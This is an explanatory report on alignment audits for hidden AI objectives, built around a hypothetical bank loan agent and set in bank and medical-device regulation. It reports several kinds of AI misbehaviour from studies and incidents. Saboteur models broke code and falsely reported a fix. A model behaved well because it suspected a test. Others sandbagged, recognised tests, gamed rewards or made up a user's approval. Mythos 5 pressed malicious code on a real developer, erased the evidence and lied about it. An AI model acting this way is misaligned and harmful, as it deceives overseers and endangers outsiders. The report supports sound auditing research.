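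Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model. The game may also overstate the value of training data, because a small set of documents will not always explain real misbehaviour. If the loan agent came to favour the broker because the vendor rewarded quick closings, no document would mention the preference. An auditor would have to examine the rewards and notice whose loans closed quickly.

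### Reading a model's internal activity

Auditors with white-box access can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. Suppose the bank hides the broker's name from the loan agent. If a probe can still predict the broker from the agent's activations, the agent has access to clues about who sent the file. The probe would not show that the agent uses those clues, and the auditor needs to suspect that the broker's identity affects the agent's decisions before training it.

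Auditors can use a sparse autoencoder without suspecting a specific objective, but general-purpose ones have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues used one that was not built for their replicated model and found a single feature that was active whenever the model exploited any of several different mistakes. The feature was a good clue that the behaviours had a common cause, but they did not test whether an auditor would have recognised it as one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents an autoencoder trained on general text, and it did not reliably help them identify the original model's objective.

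Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which uses two modified copies of the model under investigation. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. In principle, a useful description of the loan agent's activations as it skipped a question might mention the broker.

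Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which AI auditors investigated the model from the blind game without access to its training data. Auditors with the new tool identified the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of attempts, and those without it in less than 3%. The tool helps with the fourth team's problem, but auditors using it still fail most of the time. It also requires the model's weights and an expensive training process, so a bank that can only send messages to a hosted model could not use it.

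The descriptions can also be wrong, and some refer to phrases that do not appear in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words, and they also look for confirmation by other methods. An auditor should treat a description that mentions the broker as a reason to run more paired applications.

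The tool can also reveal that a model has recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, but in less than 1% of real conversations with users. These percentages are more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model believes it is being tested. If the loan agent showed a higher rate on the bank's test files than on live applications, that would suggest the test files look artificial.

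### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who can obtain the language model the vendor started with can compare it with the finished agent to narrow down the source of a preference. The auditor gives both the same instructions and the same pairs of applications. If only the finished agent favours the broker, the vendor's fine-tuning is the likely cause. If both do, the preference probably came from the original model or the instructions. The auditor can also compare the two models' activations. Researchers have used this method to infer the subject of a model's fine-tuning more accurately than by questioning the model.

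Kane and colleagues use fine-tuning to test a model for hidden behaviours. They train it on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small, random fraction of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more easily than one that does not. The fraction matters because neither model learns anything if too few weights can change, and both learn the behaviour if all of them can.

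The method distinguished their five models with hidden behaviours from the five without, which the interview methods had failed to do. It also worked on seven models another team had built, even though the training examples were only related to each hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly.

The researchers then tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes falsely claims to have run computer code. Their ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this behaviour. When they trained only 5% of the adjustable weights, the model's score for false claims was 64% of its score when they trained all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that earlier researchers had looked for in the model and not found.

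An auditor could fine-tune the loan agent on examples in which it openly favours one broker, and do the same separately for other brokers. If the agent learned to favour one broker much faster than the rest, that broker would deserve investigation. The auditor would not need to know what triggers the preference, but the supplier would have to permit this unusual form of fine-tuning. Kane and colleagues have not tested the method, or compared it with other tools, in a realistic audit.

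### What an auditor can do with an image classifier

The X-ray classifier cannot answer questions, but several of the techniques have an equivalent.

| Technique | Equivalent for the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|
| Varied conversations | Submit the same scan with different insurers' names, and with or without the details that distinguish test scans from real ones |
| Interviews and prefilled answers | None |
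| Training-data search | Ask radiologists to re-read some scans labelled normal, and compare the labelling errors by insurer |
| Comparison before and after training | Run both versions on the same scans and examine those whose urgency fell most |
| Probe | Try to predict the insurer from the classifier's activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Possible in principle, but a person would have to interpret visual patterns instead of text |
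| Descriptions of activations in words | Not available in the current form, which relies on copies of a language model |

If a probe could predict a patient's insurer, the auditor would still have to find out whether that information affects the score. The auditor could remove the part of the activations that the probe relies on and score the scans again. If the targeted insurer's patients were then scored as more urgent and other patients' scores didn't change much, the classifier was probably using the information to treat those patients as less urgent.

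An auditor can make similar comparisons of inputs, data and versions for a conventional credit score. With enough access, they could try every technique on a device that uses a language model to write radiology reports.

### AuditBench

People cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. Across the models there are 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, scepticism about AI regulation, and a growing defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects.

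Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers used two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess. They taught the behaviour through either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. To prevent confessions, they trained all the models to imitate evasive answers, and in half of them they also penalised revealing answers.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of target model and tool.

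| Investigator's equipment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, writing as the user, or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and text completion, with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing as the user, with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

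Scaffolding here means another model writes varied prompts, runs them all and gives the investigator the results. The three scaffolded tools performed best, and none needs access to the target's internal activity. This is encouraging for a bank if its supplier allows prefilling or unformatted text, which many chat products do not.

In one hidden behaviour, which closely resembles the broker preference, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and treats everyone else normally. The chat-only investigator rarely discovered this, and white-box tools did not help. When the scaffolded tool made the model write as the user, it produced messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could ask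 the loan agent to write a series of typical broker emails and count how often each firm's name appears.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. In that group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. White-box tools helped on the easiest models but, on average, made results slightly worse after the stronger training.

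A dishonest vendor would probably teach the broker preference through examples of favourable treatment, and could also penalise confessions, so the lower figure may be the better guide. Even that figure could be optimistic, because narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than an objective that emerges gradually in training, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a bank would have to investigate every one, and most would be wrong even in a successful audit. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better, though.

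### When the investigator misses the evidence

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that the investigator often neglected its tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helped because it took these decisions away from the investigator.

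A tool can also draw attention to the wrong problem. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and investigators who read its summaries asked the target only about a third as many questions of their own. With Petri, they discovered much more often that a model defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone), but they discovered a model's concern for animal welfare less often (37 compared with 60). Steering towards honesty, which alters a model's activations to make it more candid, led some models to report faults they did not have.

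The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles. A bank's auditor could make the same mistake with a feature for "referral", a word that appears in many innocent loan files. The vendor of an auditing tool should therefore report both how often it produces a relevant clue and how often people or agents using it reach the right answer.

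### From a suspicious result to a cause

Finding the cause of a behavior helps an auditor distinguish an objective from an ordinary error and decide how to fix it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of the model's activity that suggested it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, so the word "vodka" could not be the only cause. They eventually found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

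An auditor who found that the loan agent favoured one broker could use the same method. The auditor could first remove the broker's name to see whether the agent relies on it. If the preference remained, the auditor could remove the standard phrases in the broker's cover notes. The vendor's training records might then show that the vendor had rewarded the agent for quick closings. To test that explanation, the vendor could retrain a copy without the reward and check whether the preference disappeared.

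Auditors can also search in the wrong place. In the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI auditors with access to all the training data did worse than those that could search only the early data, where the invented Oxford documents were. Auditors with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from later training and mainly searched there. A bank might similarly concentrate on the vendor's fine-tuning because that is the part it can ask about.

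### How Anthropic reports its audits

AI companies publish the results of such work in system cards, long reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic has audited models before release since at least Claude Opus 4, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an audit too large for a bank to repeat easily. It combined automated conversations, white-box analysis, a review of training data, monitoring of staff use and reports from outside testers. Experts read hundreds of transcripts, and the company generated tens of thousands for targeted tests.

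The review of training data found that some computer-use exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords, and that related cheating had spread to other exercises. Monitoring of staff use also found a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval and the model made up a quotation from the user. Such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that they served the user's task rather than an independent goal. Even so, a bank should not let the loan agent itself report that an officer has approved a file.

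Anthropic also reports that its own tests missed the model reading files outside the restricted environment where it was supposed to work, and that an outside partner noticed it. The company says its automated audit has little coverage of very long tasks or of several agents working together, and that some behaviours are too rare to describe well with any practical number of investigations.

The card mostly covers the model rather than products built on it. The loan agent's instructions, tools and fine-tuning are added later, so a good result in the card would not show that the agent treats brokers equally. Surrounding software can change the result even without fine-tuning. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with safeguards that pass some requests to older models, and the combination scored slightly worse for alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone. This was because the older models answered some requests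 that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a white-box measure of whether the model recognised a test and let that affect a significant choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts reached the threshold, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card gives little information about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the model would behave better or worse outside the test.

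*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that most of the AI evaluators belong to the same family as the model they judge and may share its assumptions. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. It found some omissions but no material misrepresentation. This is a useful check on the company's candour, but it does not address the concern about shared assumptions. A trial by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, provides stronger evidence that Anthropic's audits can catch open sabotage.

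Anthropic expresses its overall confidence in words. In the Fable 5.1 card, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument behind these ratings into separate claims and lists their limitations. One claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The corresponding claim for severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is that the expected harm is low.

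A preference for one broker appears only in certain contexts and is far from catastrophic, so a bank's loan agent could have one even if Anthropic's ratings were correct. To rule it out with any confidence, an auditor would have to test the finished agent on loan files and state which brokers, application types and versions the tests covered.

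## Measuring how often alignment audits miss

Suppose an auditor does all of this for the loan agent and finds nothing wrong. How much this should reassure the bank depends on how often such audits miss a hidden objective. Researchers estimate that rate by auditing models whose objectives they already know.

### What a clean audit is worth

Assume that 2% of agents like this one have a hidden objective, that an audit detects 60% of those, and that it raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. These figures are invented. Out of 10,000 agents, the audits would turn out like this:

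| | Hidden objective | No hidden objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Clean audit | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,390 agents with a clean audit, 80 have a hidden objective, so a clean audit lowers the chance that an agent has one from 2% to 0.85%. An alarm raises that chance to about 20% (120 of the 610 flagged agents), so about four in five alarms are false.

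In general, if p is the chance before the audit, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the chance after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The false-alarm rate, f, hardly affects this figure, but it greatly affects how likely a hidden objective is after an alarm. If f were 1% instead of 5%, the chance of a hidden objective would be 0.82% after a clean audit and 55% after an alarm.

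The result also depends on the starting probability, and nobody knows what that should be. If the bank had reason to distrust the vendor and started from 20%, a clean audit would still leave a 9.5% chance that the system has a hidden objective.

A second audit may add less than the bank expects. If two audits missed objectives independently, two clean results would reduce the original 2% to 0.36%. But if the first audit failed because the agent recognised the test files, a second audit with similar files would probably fail too.

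### Three models that sabotaged Anthropic

In January 2026 Anthropic reported a blind game that tested whether its usual pre-release audit would catch a model working against the company. Treutlein and colleagues started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code and projects, and trained three copies to sabotage the company's work. They trained one copy on examples of doing as much damage as possible and the other two on examples of subtler damage. One of those two also trained on invented documents that described a motive for the sabotage. The game also included two benign models, the starting version and a copy trained on documents about how Claude should behave.

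The saboteurs deleted data, broke working code and gave unhelpful answers. In one test, a supposed employee asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that checked AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur stopped the crashes by making the checks return nothing, then reported that it had fixed the program. The saboteurs did most of their damage in work for Anthropic. On coding tasks from ordinary users, the two subtler saboteurs committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time.

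An automated investigator produced about 2,100 transcripts from 700 scenarios. A human auditor, who did not know which of the five models were saboteurs, then had two hours to study the results. The auditor classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was trying to harm the company. The auditor was somewhat suspicious of the two benign models but put the chance that either was a saboteur below 50%.

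The automated investigator alone would have exposed only the most destructive model. It flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two but lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into averages and a summary. The human auditor recovered it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. A bank that commissions an audit should therefore ask for those transcripts as well as the summary.

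A method that catches three saboteurs out of three could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 37%, because a method with that rate would catch all three in about one game in 20. Two benign models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well.

Treutlein and colleagues call these models "overt" saboteurs because they did not train the models to evade an audit. Every saboteur sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain, and the auditor needed to find only a few examples. Each of the loan agent's favours is defensible on its own, so an auditor would have to compare averages across many files. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated investigators do this effectively with their current tools.

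A saboteur might also behave well because it suspects a test. In one transcript, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur refused, after writing in its private reasoning that if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later. An auditor who could read only the reply would have counted the refusal in the saboteur's favour.

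The game therefore says little about how often the audit would catch a model that conceals its objective.

### A game about deliberate underperformance

An AI system can also mislead a tester by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Suppose the bank hides brokers' names from the loan agent, then tests whether the agent can still work out who sent each file. If the agent can tell but guesses wrong on purpose, the bank will conclude that hiding the names was enough to stop it from identifying the brokers.

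*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, with two partners. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, which the organisers could use to confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the team could give them harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to provoke false alarms.

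A second team had to identify the sandbagging models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each of them and at most 50% to each honest model, with evidence that a referee could follow.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, which helped them find the sandbagger they had missed. They still classified only two of the five correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5.

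| Method | How it performed |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying the prompts | Missed a sandbagger and made honest models look suspicious |
| Probes of internal activity | Correctly indicated one sandbagger on many tests, but also raised false alarms and gave results the auditors found hard to trust |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in every sandbagger, but sometimes improved honest models too |
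| Training on different tests, or training the model not to refuse | Did not reliably reveal or remove sandbagging |

The false alarms matter as much as the miss. If an audit flags every honest model, as this one did in the first phase, a bank has no reason to reject a product because the audit flagged it.

Training on a correct answer was the best detection method, and it was even better at removing the underperformance. Removing it may be enough for the bank, which could train a copy of the loan agent on a few files correctly matched to their brokers and repeat the test. If the copy can now identify brokers from the remaining details, hiding the names won't work, whether or not the original agent was sandbagging. The supplier would have to permit the training.

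Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbagging models may have been easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms to serve its own aim. Their tests also had clear right answers, which a written loan recommendation does not. They could not estimate a general detection rate because they had only one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game.

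### What Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026

Both games used models that researchers had trained to misbehave. In July 2026 AISI encountered misconduct that nobody had planned while testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had real internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

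UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions in total, of which Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs.

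In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the real target might later install. It submitted malicious code to the project of a developer with no connection to the test, and created several fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When another user publicly identified the malware, Mythos 5 rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and claimed it had included the malicious part by accident, The Record reports. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

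During the attack, Mythos 5 described the developer as a "persona" that was part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report behind that post, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it about the developer.

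With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. They note that a developer would normally put such a limit in the main instructions rather than in a summary, so this may not fairly measure how well the model obeys a direct prohibition.

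Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked just whether the developer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 clearly showed the gap.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the developer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, it treated the year 2026 on the system clock as a sign of a fake environment, although it was 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the model's underlying aim was probably to complete the assigned task.

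That makes the incident an imperfect example of a hidden objective, because the model was not secretly serving anyone. It still suggests that auditors can't rely on interviews and have to check what the loan agent does with the files. If the bank asked, the agent might agree that it would be wrong to go easier on one broker's clients, but still do so when it processes difficult files, and record a plausible reason each time.

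Plausible reasons can also mislead monitoring software. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's conduct because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

Reviews of past records can miss misconduct too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had entered outside systems without permission. The company found three. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

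### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave well for the auditor. It may also do things it would avoid in real use, because it thinks its surroundings are simulated, and the audit will then overstate the problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both in a larger study, which tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among newer Claude models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5.

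The newer models also suspected an alignment test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the apparent improvement comes from better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the change.

In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. A model may therefore be able to recognise many more tests than it mentions in its reasoning, although the question may have prompted some of those answers.

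In 89% of runs, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but the researchers do not know whether it would do so on the real internet.

System cards give figures for other situations. Mythos 5.2 reached Anthropic's threshold for test recognition in 43% of audit transcripts. OpenAI reported in a September 2026 card that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though that traffic was real work. These percentages measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. But the OpenAI figure shows that a model can mistake real work for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, so misconduct still deserves attention when a model appears to think it is being tested.

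Suppose the bank's audit detects 60% of hidden objectives when the agent doesn't recognise the audit and none when it does. If the agent recognises half of all audits, the detection rate falls to 30%, and the chance of a hidden objective after a clean result rises from 0.85% to 1.5%.

A clean result may also reflect a lack of opportunity. GPT-5.5 did not deliver malicious code in any of its 500 runs, but when it stopped, it mainly cited practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of the task. This is another reason for the bank to test the agent on borderline files, where favouritism is easy.

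### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The alignment audit is one of four grounds that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives for thinking that severe, general misalignment has not gone unnoticed. The others are experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, and the way the company trained the current models. Anthropic rates such unnoticed misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground separately, and "very unlikely" overall.

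Several moderately good arguments can together justify more confidence than any one of them, provided they would not all fail for the same reason. A model's ability to recognise tests could weaken at least two of these arguments, because past experience with Claude models also depends partly on tests. Anthropic acknowledges the limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

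METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

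They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was itself limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

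METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the model's capabilities were limited. That should do little to reassure a bank, because even a model with limited capabilities could favour a broker. The bank would have to rely on alignment training, safeguards and audits, which are the parts of Anthropic's case that METR found less convincing.

Other AI companies face the same difficulty. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

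### Are deliberately flawed models good stand-ins?

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known hidden objective or behaviour. The term comes from biology, where researchers study mice and fruit flies in place of people. The saboteurs and sandbaggers were model organisms, and so were the models in AuditBench and those that Marks and colleagues built for their auditing game. A detection rate measured on model organisms applies to a real product only if the product is similar enough to them.

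The best argument for model organisms is that researchers already know what an audit should find. If they counted only hidden objectives found in real products, they would have no record of the ones that everyone missed, and audits would appear to catch everything.

Model organisms may also be harder to catch than models that develop hidden objectives on their own. In the sandbagging game, one team designed the models to defeat the auditors, whereas nobody deliberately disguises an aim that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out its own strategy might write down reasoning that auditors could read. In Anthropic's game, even the benign models misbehaved more than released Claude models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

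Narrow fine-tuning may leave clear traces in test models, and there are other reasons to think real cases would be harder to detect. Treutlein and colleagues got incriminating statements from their saboteur models by prefilling answers and reading private reasoning, but they warn that these methods may work only because of how they trained the models. A model with an aim of its own might also adapt when auditors try to restore its performance, unlike a sandbagger that follows a simple rule of responding to a password.

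How well a model organism represents a real hidden objective probably depends on how that objective arose. A dishonest vendor would create the broker preference much as researchers create one in a model organism, by training the agent on examples. A detection rate from model organisms is a reasonable guide to that case if the researchers also trained their models to hide their objectives. It is a weaker guide to a preference that emerged because the vendor rewarded quick closings. Nobody knows whether the detection rate for such preferences is higher or lower, so a cautious bank should also calculate the result with a lower rate. The table keeps the 2% starting chance and the 5% false-alarm rate.

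| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.21% | 27% |
| 60% | 0.85% | 20% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 4% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 2% |

At a detection rate of 5%, the audit raises alarms equally often for agents with and without a hidden objective, so its result doesn't help tell them apart. A bank could mistakenly use the 60% row because researchers measured that rate, when its own agent belongs in the 10% row. It would then believe the audit had more than halved the risk, when the risk had hardly changed.

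The two origins can also occur together. Suppose someone planted half of the hidden objectives and the other half arose in training, and the audit detects 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second. A clean audit then leaves a 1.3% chance of a hidden objective, and two-thirds of the objectives it missed arose in training. The bank should therefore shift some of its concern from dishonest vendors to honest ones that don't know about the problem.

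Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by building model organisms whose hidden preferences arise as a side effect of training. A vendor could train several copies of the loan agent with a reward for quick closings, then use thousands of paired applications to check which copies favoured a broker. Auditors who did not know the results could then examine every copy. Their success rate would better indicate how often audits catch accidental preferences than their success rate on models deliberately trained to favour a broker.

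## Adding an alignment audit to bank validation and device review

Neither SR 26-2 nor the FDA's guidance calls for an alignment audit, but a bank or device maker could fit one into its existing steps. An audit with a known miss rate would add evidence that accuracy tests can't provide, if the auditor has enough access to the system.

### What would change in each review

Seven additions would cover the gaps. Most are inferences from the existing texts, although parts of them come from published work.

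| Where it goes | Addition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bank: statement of purpose | A list of prohibited objectives | Inference from SR 26-2, which recommends the statement but not the list |
| Bank: conceptual soundness | An alignment audit | Inference from SR 26-2, which accepts interpretability measures and outside validators |
| Bank: effective challenge | Models with planted preferences, to test the validators | Researchers have published this method for AI auditors; using it in banks is an inference |
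| Bank: ongoing monitoring | Comparisons of what an agent does as well as what it concludes | Inference from the OCC's November framework, which covers agents but leaves the comparisons to the bank |
| Device: risk management file | A hidden objective as a named hazard | Inference from ISO 14971 |
| Device: premarket submission | Evidence from an audit | Inference, though the FDA has suggested confidential files on foundation models that could hold such evidence |
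| Device: PCCP | A condition for repeating the audit | Inference from the plan's modification protocol |

The FDA could enforce its additions through premarket review and the PCCP. A bank would have to adopt its additions as its own policy and write them into its contracts, because SR 26-2 isn't enforceable and excludes the loan agent.

### The four bank additions

The first addition is a sentence or two in the statement of purpose. The bank might write that, when applicants have the same finances, the loan agent's questions, searches and recommendations must not depend on who submitted the application or who earns money from the loan. If the contract repeats that wording, the bank can hold the vendor to it when a test finds such a preference.

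The audit belongs under conceptual soundness, where the validator already asks why a model gives the answers it does. A bank without suitable staff could hire an outside auditor. The Federal Reserve says that internal or outside parties can validate a vendor's product, though the bank should oversee outside work and make it part of its wider risk management.

To test its validators, the bank could then ask the vendor to train 20 copies of the loan agent to favour various brokers, mix them with 20 ordinary copies, and have the validators examine all 40 without knowing which are which. If they caught 12 of the 20 altered copies, the detection rate would be 60%, but with so few copies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If 2% of real agents have a hidden objective and the audit wrongly flags 5% of the others, an agent that passes would still have a 0.4% to 1.4% chance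 of having a hidden objective. These estimates would apply mainly to planted preferences.

Forty audits would be a lot of work for one product. A bank could start with conventional credit scores. Someone can add a 20-point rule to a copy of the scoring model in an afternoon, and the bank can then see whether its validators notice. Either way, the bank must keep the altered copies away from its live systems.

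Monitoring an agent's actions involves many comparisons, and some will look suspicious by chance. If the bank compares 50 brokers on five measures, such as the number of follow-up questions and the age of the payslips the agent accepts, it makes 250 comparisons a month. If it investigates every result that would occur by chance one time in 20, it will investigate about 12 false alarms a month. A threshold of one in 1,000 would produce about one false alarm every four months, and a preference as large as the loan agent's (two questions instead of three, across 200 applications) should still stand out.

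### The three device additions

A manufacturer could enter the hazard in its risk file as "the software serves an aim other than its intended use" and then list the possible causes. An employee may have planted a rule, someone may have altered the training data, the aim may have arisen from the way the manufacturer trained the model, or it may have come with a purchased foundation model. The list is useful because each cause needs a different control, and the last one requires the manufacturer to question its supplier. The FDA could include this hazard when it finalizes its draft guidance on AI devices.

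The submission should let a reviewer judge the audit as well as its result. The manufacturer would state which version the auditor examined, what access the auditor had, how many times each test ran, how often the same methods found planted objectives, and which odd results nobody could explain. For the X-ray triage device, this might fill two pages, mostly about swapping insurers' names. A device that drafts radiology reports would need much more.

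The last addition is an audit requirement for updates, which would fit in the modification protocol that the FDA already reviews in each PCCP. The X-ray device's plan could require the header-swapping test after every retraining, and a full audit whenever the manufacturer changes the underlying model, the source of the labels or what the training rewards. If the manufacturer could not explain or remove a preference found by the audit, it could not release the update.

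### Getting access to the system

Access is the hardest requirement because several companies each control part of what an auditor needs. For the loan agent, the parts are divided roughly like this:

| What the auditor needs | Who controls it | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, past applications and a way to submit test files | The bank, with the vendor's permission | Differences in how the agent treats each broker |
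| System prompt, fine-tuning data and rewards | The vendor | An instruction or reward that favours a broker |
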